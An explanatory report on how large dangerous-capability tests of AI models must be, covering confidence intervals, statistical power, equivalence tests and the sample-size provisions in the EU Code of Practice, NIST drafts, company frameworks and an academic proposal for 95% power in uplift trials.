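# Minimum sample sizes and detectable effects for dangerous-capability tests of AI models

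## What is a dangerous-capability test, and what does its size decide?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or can help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. AI developers and public bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model is released. The results help determine which safeguards the model needs before the public can use it.

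Many dangerous-capability tests are small, with, for example, ten attempts at a simulated network attack or forty questions on laboratory work, so their results are uncertain. Regulators and companies therefore have to decide whether to set a minimum standard. This could be a minimum number of questions, attempts or human participants, or the smallest effect that a test must be able to detect.

### Three kinds of test

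Question sets are the quickest tests to run. Experts write the questions, the model answers them, and its score is the share it gets right. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's overview of practice, names two sets in common use for biology. LAB-Bench covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy covers knowledge that might interest someone with bad intentions. Both measure skills related to building a weapon without having the model build one, so someone then has to argue what those skills imply about the danger. Each question is called an *item*. A model can answer the same item differently each time, so testers may ask it several times, and each attempt is called a *trial*.

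In an agent task, the model acts instead of answering. It gets a computer, some software tools and a goal, such as breaking into a network that the testers have built. The simpler tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Larger simulations, called cyber ranges, string many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step range that runs from initial reconnaissance to taking over a company network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. This result comes from ten trials of one item, while AISI's capture-the-flag tests have many items and give recent models about five trials at each.

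The scoring rule also matters. AISI reports an average success rate over all trials. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for cyber risk, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. This kind of score rises with the number of trials. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 41% chance of at least one success in five trials and an 88% chance in twenty.

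An uplift trial tests how much an AI model helps people complete tasks, such as laboratory procedures relevant to engineering a pathogen. Researchers recruit participants, often biology novices, and randomly assign them to two groups that attempt the same tasks. One group has the AI model, and the other has only ordinary tools such as the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. The unit is the participant, so someone who sends the model a thousand messages still supplies one result. The Frontier Model Forum considers such simulations of a real threat the most realistic tests available, but also extremely resource intensive and perhaps not feasible for every model.

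### From a score to a decision

AI companies' safety frameworks set out how they will handle severe risks. These frameworks tie test results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each area of risk. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

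No question set directly measures whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, which is a score that would suggest the model may have crossed the capability threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Otherwise, the group can call for safeguards or for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.

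A developer can release a model with fewer safeguards after a *null result*, which is a test result that shows no dangerous capability or no significant effect. A false alarm delays the developer and costs it money. A *false negative* is a null result for a model that does have the capability. It leads to the public getting the model without the safeguards it needs, and nothing in the test report reveals the mistake.

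A company cannot decide from scores alone whether a model meets a capability threshold, and it can choose to treat doubt as a reason for caution. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, then unreleased, and stepped up the testing of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports that after further tests the company believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves these decisions to the advisory group's judgment, but the company was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

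### What more items buy

A model that answers 20 of 40 questions correctly scores 50%. It would probably score somewhat differently on another 40 questions of the same kind, because some would happen to suit it and others would not. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that would capture the model's true score about 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times with fresh questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard formula for this interval to language models. For a score of 50%, the interval extends about 15 points either way with 40 questions, from 35% to 65%, and about 5.5 points either way with 322.

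If the company treats a true score of 60% as a warning sign, a score of 50% on 322 items is clearly below it. On 40 items, the interval around 50% includes 60%, so the model's true score could still be 60%. A model with a true score of 60% would score 50% or less about 13% of the time on 40 items, and almost never on 322. Precision grows more slowly than the number of items. Eight times as many items cut the interval to a little over a third of its width, and *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), written for medicine, gives the rule of thumb that halving an interval takes about four times the sample.

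*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a test of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80% or more. Suppose an older model, which its developer released without special safeguards, has a true score of 50%, and the developer wants to know whether a new model is better. With 40 items, the new model would have to be about 22 points better for the test to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, one too large to attribute to chance at the usual 5% level. With 322 items, a difference of about 8 points would be enough.

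The minimum detectable effect is therefore much larger than the 15-point margin on the score. A 40-item test would miss a true improvement of 15 points more often than not, and medical statisticians call such a study underpowered. A developer who found no significant difference on this test would have little basis for concluding that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

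Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could. Three successes in ten are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but the claim that the model has the ability does not depend on the exact rate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that successes establish a lower bound on what a model can do, while failures do not establish an upper bound. Their point about successes holds best on tasks that a model cannot pass by luck. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so three right answers out of ten would not show that the model has the ability.

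Showing that a capability is absent, or at least rare, takes many failed runs. The relevant measure is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest true success rate still compatible with the observed result at a stated confidence. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range as of December 2026, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

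A model that succeeds in all twelve runs of a test can clearly do the task. If it fails all twelve, the upper 95% bound on its success rate is still 22%. A model that breaks in one time in five could therefore fail all twelve runs, and a much lower success rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Zero successes in 40 independent trials lower the bound to about 7%, and zero in 322 lower it to just under 1%.

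A test that finds no instances of a behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when the behaviour is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to draw harmful outputs from a model, and the same arithmetic applies to capability tests. If one model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and a safer one does so once in 2,000, a run of 520 prompts without a harmful output barely helps to tell them apart, because the worse model is 77% as likely as the safer one to produce such a run.

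For common behaviours, a test that finds no harmful outputs can be informative, provided it is large enough relative to the behaviour's rarity. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the worse model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Finding none is then strong evidence that the tested model is the safer one, and Kaur calculates that this carries more weight than a single harmful output would.

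Adding items to a test does not help if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. With the original setup, a test ten times as large would have given a more precise estimate but still greatly understated the model's ability.

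Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI range that concerns industrial control systems. AISI warned against taking this as proof that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The two versions differ, so it is unclear whether the earlier failure was a false negative.

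### What a minimum could fix

A rule could set a minimum number of items, which determines how well a test represents the wider field it samples. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on all similar questions. Safety decisions depend mostly on the expected accuracy, because a terrorist could ask questions that aren't among the 40 on the test.

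A minimum number of trials per item would reduce the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question, but it cannot make up for having too few items. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance. On the 40-item test, that would shrink the margin from 15 points to about 9, which is still wider than the 5.5 points that 322 items give with one trial each. AISI has run into this limit with its estimates for long hacking tasks, which rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and more runs of them would provide little evidence about its performance on other long tasks.

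For an uplift trial, the minimum sample size is the number of participants needed in each group. Giving the same few people more tasks is a poor substitute for recruiting more participants.

The rule could instead fix the minimum detectable effect and leave every count open. A test would then need, say, an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 points, and the developer would work out how many items, trials or participants that takes. This approach can allow for things that a count ignores, such as whether 40 items are 40 separate questions or ten questions in four wordings each. It also requires someone to decide how large an effect is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum lists that judgment, the level of performance at which a model really lowers the barriers to serious harm, among the hardest parts of the exercise.

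## What do present rules require, and which minimums have been proposed?

The European Union has the most detailed public rules on dangerous-capability tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how developers can meet this requirement. Its safety and security chapter mentions sample size and statistical power but sets no minimum for either.

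The Code appeared in July 2025. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models carry systemic risk. These companies do not have to sign it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they may show by other means that they comply with the Act, whose duties bind them either way and which the Commission could enforce from August 2026. When the chapter came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models. If any current text were to impose a minimum test size, it would most likely be this chapter.

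### "Large enough", without a number

Companies that sign the Code promise to test with "high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues divide this into internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to the world outside the test) and reproducibility. Sample size belongs to internal validity, which means results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free of flaws that could undermine them. The glossary lists about a dozen ways a developer may show internal validity, including "large enough sample sizes", "measuring statistical significance and statistical power", keeping test questions out of the training data, and hiding the source of each answer from human graders.

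Because these are examples, a developer could rely on some of them and leave out power. A developer that does measure power does not have to reach any particular level, so it could find that a trial had only 30% power and go ahead. Such a trial would hardly be "large enough", but the Code sets no minimum power that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could cite to reject it.

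The glossary says that the proof of internal validity "will differ for different systemic risks and model evaluation methods". That is a fair reason not to fix a single sample size, since the Code covers question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials. But testing teams must also have enough time to design, run and analyse their evaluations, and there the Code does give a figure, of at least 20 business days, as appropriate for most risks and methods. It could similarly have given a statistical power and a detectable effect that suit most tests, and let developers justify exceptions.

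The Code sets one number that resembles a sample size. For each relevant evaluation, developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can read these samples to see what the model did, but five are far too few to measure how often it did it. If a model shows a behavior in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five random runs will include it. The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but the Code doesn't specify how many.

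The requirement that evaluations be "at least state-of-the-art" could also be used against a very small test. The glossary defines this term as the forefront of research, beyond what developers commonly accept as best practice. If several developers began to run uplift trials with hundreds of people, a competitor would struggle to defend a trial with 24, but until someone runs those larger trials, the requirement creates no such pressure.

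The Code's safety margin may matter more. Developers must define measurable levels of risk for their models and leave a margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a model has reached one. Samwald and colleagues give failure to bring out a model's full ability as an example of this uncertainty. They do not list sampling error, but it surely makes the assessment uncertain too. Suppose a dangerous level begins at a true score of 60%, and a developer clears a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it. To be cleared, the model could get at most 17 items right on a 40-item test (43%), or 175 on a 322-item test (54%). A developer that interpreted the margin this way would have a reason to write more items, because with a small test it would have to treat harmless models as dangerous. The Code, however, requires only a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", and a developer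 can argue that its own margin is appropriate.

The full standard of rigour applies to the assessment before release. While a model is still in development, signatories can use "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as quick automated tests, which do not have to meet that standard.

### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

Test size has a more direct effect in the Code's exemption for models that are no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

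A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. No known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is expected to materially raise the risk. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model "within a negligible margin of error". The developer is then exempt from several duties for that risk, including the duty to have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

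Some margin is unavoidable, because a rule without one would exempt almost nobody. If two models are equally capable, chance alone will put the new one ahead on any one benchmark about half the time. On five benchmarks with independent errors, the new model would score level with or behind the old one on all five only about 3% of the time.

A margin of error depends on the size of the test. With 40 items and scores near 50%, the difference between two models' scores is uncertain by about 22 points either way, if their errors are independent. A developer could report that a new model scored 15 points higher and that this was within the margin of error, which would be correct but not reassuring. The word "negligible" should rule this out, since a 22-point margin is not negligible. Reducing the uncertainty to 2 points would take about 4,800 items. Giving both models the same questions lowers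 that number, often considerably, because some of the luck in the choice of questions then affects both scores equally.

Samwald and colleagues add a safeguard against the lenient reading by requiring developers to allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". If applied strictly, this requirement reverses the incentive, because a smaller benchmark needs a wider margin. On a 40-item benchmark, the new model would have to score about 22 points below the reference model before the developer could be confident that it was no more capable. On 322 items, 8 points would be enough. The Code does not specify how wide the safety margin must be, or which of the two margins prevails when a new model scores slightly higher on a small benchmark.

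Errors should not build up from one model to the next, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment does not seem to qualify as a reference model. This would stop a developer from comparing each release with the one before it and letting capabilities rise in steps too small for its benchmarks to detect. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the duties it had skipped.

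### Guidance that recommends a power calculation

In the United States, NIST has written voluntary guidance on the same subject. In January 2026, it announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers question sets and other tests that a computer can score, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. It was still a draft when an international group of government institutes cited it in July.

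The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reported from a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and comes closer than the EU Code to telling evaluators how to choose a sample size. It recommends that evaluators use power analysis "where possible" to decide how many items they need, run several trials of each item, and report results with a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. It sets no minimum number of items or required level of power, and evaluators are free to weigh power against cost.

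The document addresses only outside evaluators who use existing question sets, and it does not cover writing new tests or interpreting results. It also excludes agent tasks and uplift trials, which often have the smallest samples. It therefore does not cover AISI's simulated networks, with ten or twelve attempts each.

Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best performance out of a model, and if they use the same questions for this and for the final score, that score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests setting aside a handful of items for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, which leaves 20–30% for the final score. With 40 items, that is only 8 to 12. A model that answered 5 of 10 correctly could have a true score from 19% to 81%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes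 that what matters is the absolute number of items in each part. The practice is sound, but it means that a regulator who wanted every reported score to rest on 300 items might need to require a test set of 1,000 or more.

For uplift trials, the Network refers evaluators to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. ("GPAI" is the EU's abbreviation for general-purpose AI.) The paper collects practices from fields such as statistics, psychology and economics that might help developers achieve the three qualities the EU Code requires. RAND is a private body, and its suggestions are not binding.

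NIST has since drafted guidance on uplift trials as well, titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is short for super intelligence). The first draft opened for public comment on 24 November 2026. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so American guidance on these trials will not be final before then.

### American laws, bills and company frameworks

American state laws have so far regulated what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Neither law sets a minimum number of test items or participants, or a minimum statistical power. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how their frameworks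 incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If NIST's final guidance recommended a minimum, a developer would therefore find it awkward to ignore, though it would be free to choose something else and explain why.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who sees the details of a test could find that it was very small, but would need a standard to judge whether it was too small.

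Three congressional proposals from late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. A regulator that approves models has to decide how much evidence is enough, so it would have to consider test size from its first application, even if Congress had set no minimum.

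The federal government also has a voluntary testing framework, but the public cannot tell whether it sets any minimum. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials may have good reasons to hide the questions in a test for biological weapons, but disclosing the number of questions or the test's statistical power seems less likely to help an attacker.

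Companies' frameworks express their capability thresholds in words. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 commitments of three developers. OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, which is help beyond what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic's commitment concerned models that "significantly help" people to use weapons of mass destruction, and Google's concerned help with "high impact cyber attacks". Anyone planning a trial would first have to turn "meaningful" or "significantly" into a number, because the sample size depends on it. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, each company has done this differently, with different tasks and scoring, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to a numerical rule with its indicative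 thresholds, but these do not specify how many items a score should be based on.

### The proposal for 95% power

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also contains the most specific proposal for a minimum, which concerns uplift trials. It is a non-binding academic position paper by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers want uplift trials to compare three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether participants contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer.

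Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If 10% of the control group and 50% of the AI group complete a task, the ratio is 5. If nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody in the AI group does, the ratio is infinite. The researchers treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

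Vaccaro and colleagues' central argument is that, in a test for catastrophic misuse, missing a real effect is worse than reporting one that isn't there, the error behavioural scientists usually worry about most. They therefore propose that each trial should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, at the usual 5% significance level. Raising power from the customary 80% to 95% cuts the chance of missing such an effect from one in five to one in twenty, but requires about two-thirds more participants. Many journals already require similar power for Registered Reports, which are studies accepted before anyone knows their results.

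One proposal gives a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect worth detecting. The sample size needed to detect it depends on how many people succeed without the model. If 10% do, a trial needs roughly 30 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise, to 50%. If only 1% do, it needs about 470 per group to have the same chance of detecting a fivefold rise, to 5%. A rule written as a ratio would therefore need to specify the baseline as well. Hardly any novices succeed at many dangerous tasks, so tests of those tasks may need the larger samples.

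Five may also be too high. The largest uplift in the public trials that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed was 2.5, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a task of drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon. A trial with 30 people per group and a 10% baseline would detect an uplift of that size about one time in three. A company could meet the suggested standard and usually detect no effect, even if its model more than doubled people's success. A power calculation can't determine whether a 2.5-fold uplift is acceptable, because that is a judgment about biosecurity. Their proposal requires trial designers to state that judgment in advance.

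When researchers measure several outcomes, they often apply a stricter significance threshold to each one to limit false positives. Under the common Bonferroni correction, a trial with ten outcomes tests each at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds can hide real dangers, and they ask for both corrected and uncorrected results.

Because a small trial can easily produce a null result, the proposed rule for null results is an *equivalence test*. Before the trial, the researchers decide which effects would be small enough to ignore, such as anything under 10 percentage points in either direction. They then run two tests, one for whether the true effect lies above this range and one for whether it lies below. They may claim that the model makes no important difference only if they can reject both possibilities, which in practice means that the 90%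 confidence interval must lie entirely within the range.

Suppose that 20% of the control group and 22% of the AI group succeed. With 30 people per group, the interval runs from about 15 points worse to 19 points better. The usual test shows no significant difference, but the equivalence test fails because an improvement of 19 points remains possible. With 350 people per group and the same success rates, the interval runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better, and the researchers can claim equivalence. A developer that wants to use a null result as evidence of safety then has to pay for a trial large enough to support it. For safety, only the upper side of the interval matters, because the concern is that a model makes terrorists more competent. Testing that side alone would cost somewhat less.

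Finally, Vaccaro and colleagues propose preregistration, in which researchers record a study's design, sample size and decision rule before they see the data. This stops a developer from ending a trial when the results suit it or choosing the most reassuring of several outcomes afterwards. Public registers are common in medicine, but publishing the plan for a bioweapons trial could be dangerous, so they want government institutes such as the UK's AISI to host a secure register, with restricted access for auditors and an independent review of each trial's methods before it begins.

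The researchers accept that developers cannot run a full trial for every new model, since a large trial can take months and new models come out much faster. They suggest using past trials to learn how scores on ordinary benchmarks predict uplift, and running new trials as spot checks or when predicted uplift passes a set level. Far too few trials have been run to make such predictions yet, so for some years a rule based on this approach would have to specify which models need their own trial.

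### How large past trials were

To show how far practice is from their standard, Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public trials of language models on harmful tasks. Four of the entries have no sample size at all, including both of those in which a significant effect appeared. These are the other five:

| Organisation | Task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Acquire an infectious virus | 24 (8 per group) | Not given |
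| Anthropic | Answer questions related to weapons of mass destruction | 30 (10 per group) | Not given |
| RAND | Plan a biological attack | 15 teams (4 to 6 per group) | 0.94 |
| Meta | Complete a cybersecurity challenge | 62, each tested at every stage | Not given |
| OpenAI | Do research tasks for creating a biological threat | 100 (25 per group) | 1.15 |

All five were null results. The smallest, Anthropic's, had eight people per group and could easily have missed a very large effect. If the outcome had been pass or fail and nobody in the control group had passed, at least five of the eight people with the model would have had to pass for the difference to be significant. Such a trial would detect a rise in the success rate from zero to 50%, an infinite uplift by the proposed measure, only 36% of the time. Anthropic's trial was probably more sensitive because it used a graded score, which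 carries more information than a pass or fail, but outsiders cannot work out how much more sensitive without the spread of the scores. Vaccaro and colleagues list data as available for only one of the nine trials, OpenAI's.

### Other forms a minimum could take

None of the guidance described here proposes a fixed number of items or participants, and the EU Code's five samples serve another purpose. A fixed number would be the simplest rule to write and check. But tests vary, as the Code's drafters pointed out, and a number that suits multiple-choice questions would be unreasonable for a simulated network that takes a model hours to attack.

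A regulator could instead require an upper confidence bound. For example, a developer would have to show with 95% confidence that a model's true success rate at some attack is below 5%, and would choose the number of trials itself. Kaur's calculations for tests that find no harmful outputs show why such a rule would have to depend on how rare the dangerous behaviour is. The equivalence tests of Vaccaro and colleagues already apply this kind of rule to uplift, because they require the highest plausible effect to fall below a limit set in advance. The closest existing provision is the safety margin that companies accept when they sign the EU's voluntary Code.

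Disclosure is the mildest option and the only one legislators have so far adopted in any form. In the EU, developers who sign the Code must give the AI Office all relevant results and explain how they ran and scored each test, though the published summary can leave out sensitive details. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that companies also include confidence intervals and the scores of all three conditions in the reports they publish with their models. If the companies had followed that advice, readers could have judged the trials in the table without guessing, though the trials would have been no larger.

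### The objection to prescriptive rules

Some companies oppose detailed rules on method. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, commended an earlier NIST draft on AI testing because it "avoids prescriptive methods in a rapidly evolving field". It added that different forms of evaluation serve different purposes. Benchmarks, for example, compare models, while safety evaluations test a model under hostile or high-risk conditions.

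This is a good argument against a fixed count. A rule requiring 300 questions would push developers towards question sets, which are easy to enlarge, and away from agent tasks and uplift trials, which are more informative about real danger. The argument is weaker against a rule requiring a given power at a stated effect size, since developers could satisfy that with any kind of test and switch whenever a better one came along. But such a rule could not cover the open-ended testing that the EU Code also requires, in which experts probe a model for unexpected abilities. This testing has no effect size to state beforehand, so a power calculation would be meaningless.

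Governments as well as companies raise the more practical objection of cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outside evaluators are often short of resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test that need less computation can count as good practice. EU law also requires that the Code's demands on developers be proportionate to the risk.

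## How many items or trials would each kind of minimum demand?

The number of items or trials a minimum requires depends first on what the developer has to prove. A few dozen trials can show that a model does not succeed at an attack very often, but showing that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one can take thousands. The formulas behind these numbers are old and simple, but they assume that every item or trial is an independent draw, which is often untrue in dangerous-capability tests.

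### Showing that a success rate is low

If a model's true success rate is p, it fails a single trial with probability 1 − p, and it fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail 40 trials in a row about 13% of the time, so forty failures do not rule that rate out at the usual standard. It would fail 59 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound after n failures and no successes is the rate at which such a run would have exactly a 5% chance:

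upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed for any limit p a regulator might choose: n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. A limit of 5% takes 59 clean trials, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound and is easier to remember.

A rule that allows no successes often fails models that are nearly harmless. A model with a true success rate of 1% is well under a 5% limit, yet it has a 45% chance of at least one success in 59 trials, which would fail it. The developer can allow one success by running 93 trials, or two by running 124, and still keep the risk of passing a model at the 5% limit below one in twenty. A model with a true rate of 1% passes the 124-trial version 87% of the time.

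In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this kind of claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer may conclude that the model's true success rate is below a safety threshold, p0, only if a model at the threshold would be unlikely to produce so few successes. The test starts by assuming that the model is dangerous, and the developer has to disprove this. An ordinary uplift trial starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, and a small trial usually doesn't provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

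With this reversal, power becomes the chance that a harmless model is cleared, so the harm from running too few trials now falls mostly on the developer.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, a developer that reports ten runs with no successes has an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate, and very few people would say that a model that breaks into one network in four lacks the capability.

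They also propose a sequential probability ratio test, in which testers check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. The test keeps a running total that rises with each failure and drops with each success. For example, a test might have to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 1% rate, with a 5% risk of clearing a model that succeeds 5% of the time and a 20% risk of flagging one that succeeds 1% of the time. The model would then be cleared after 68 failures in a row, and each success would cancel about 39 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

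The developer would have to preregister the stopping rule. Stopping early saves less work if each trial uses a new item, because someone must write all the items before testing starts. But the unused items stay secret, so the developer can use them in the next test.

A developer usually tests for several capabilities at once. If it tests ten, accepting a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each, and the model is right at the threshold on all of them, it has about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction holds that chance to 5% but raises the number of clean trials needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 104 per capability. The correction makes false negatives rarer here, whereas in an uplift trial it can cause a real danger to be missed.

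### Showing that a score is below a threshold

On a question set, the model will get some items right, and the developer wants to show that its true score is below a set mark. Suppose the mark is 50%. The number of items depends on how far below it the model really is:

n = [1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)²

In this formula, p0 is the mark and p1 is the model's true score. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of clearing a model that is exactly at the mark, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a true score of 40%, the two terms in the numerator are about 0.82 and 0.41. The square of their sum is about 1.52, and dividing by 0.1² gives 153 items after rounding up. For a true score of 45%, the gap is half as wide and the formula gives 617 items.

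Clearing a model with a true score of 30%, which is 20 points below the threshold, would take only 37 items, so a 40-item test would usually be enough. The same test would clear a model with a true score of 40% only about a third of the time. A company would need 266 items to have 95% power to clear that model.

It is hard to fix the number of items in advance because nobody knows a model's true score beforehand. A requirement of 153 items would be more than a weak model needs and too few for a model whose true score is just under 50%. If the rule instead requires the upper confidence bound to fall below 50%, a developer with a weak model can stop at 40 items, while a developer with a borderline model has to write several hundred or accept stronger safeguards.

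### Comparing two models

Comparing two models takes more items than testing one model against a fixed score, because both models' scores have sampling error. The table gives the sample sizes needed for all three kinds of claim. The comparisons assume that the older model scores 50%, that each model gets its own set of items, and that the developer wants 80% power to detect a difference in either direction at the 5% significance level.

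| What the developer wants to show | Required size |
|---|---|
| Success rate below 5%, with no successes | 59 trials |
| Success rate below 1%, with no successes | 299 trials |
| Success rate below 0.1%, with no successes | 2,995 trials |
| Score below 50%, when the true score is 30% | 37 items |
| Score below 50%, when the true score is 40% | 153 items |
| Score below 50%, when the true score is 45% | 617 items |
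| New model better by 20 points | 93 items per model |
| New model better by 10 points | 388 items per model |
| New model better by 5 points | 1,565 items per model |

The comparison formula also applies to an uplift trial in which each participant passes or fails, with participants in place of items. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% takes 199 people in each group.

Comparing two models takes a very large number of prompts when both rarely give harmful outputs. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a model that gives harmful outputs to 1% of prompts from one that does so for 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, at 80% power and a one-sided 5% level. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts, none of which produce a harmful output. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a behaviour is rare in its new model but almost none that it is rarer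 than in the previous one. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models depends on such a comparison.

Giving both models the same items and comparing their scores item by item reduces these numbers. The reduction depends on how far the same items are hard for both models and on how many times each model answers each item.

### Why more trials cannot replace more items

Miller splits the variance of a model's average score into a between-item part, which comes from the choice of items, and a within-item part, which comes from differences in the model's answers to the same item. With n items and K trials of each, the formula is:

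variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

More trials shrink only the within-item part. More items shrink both.

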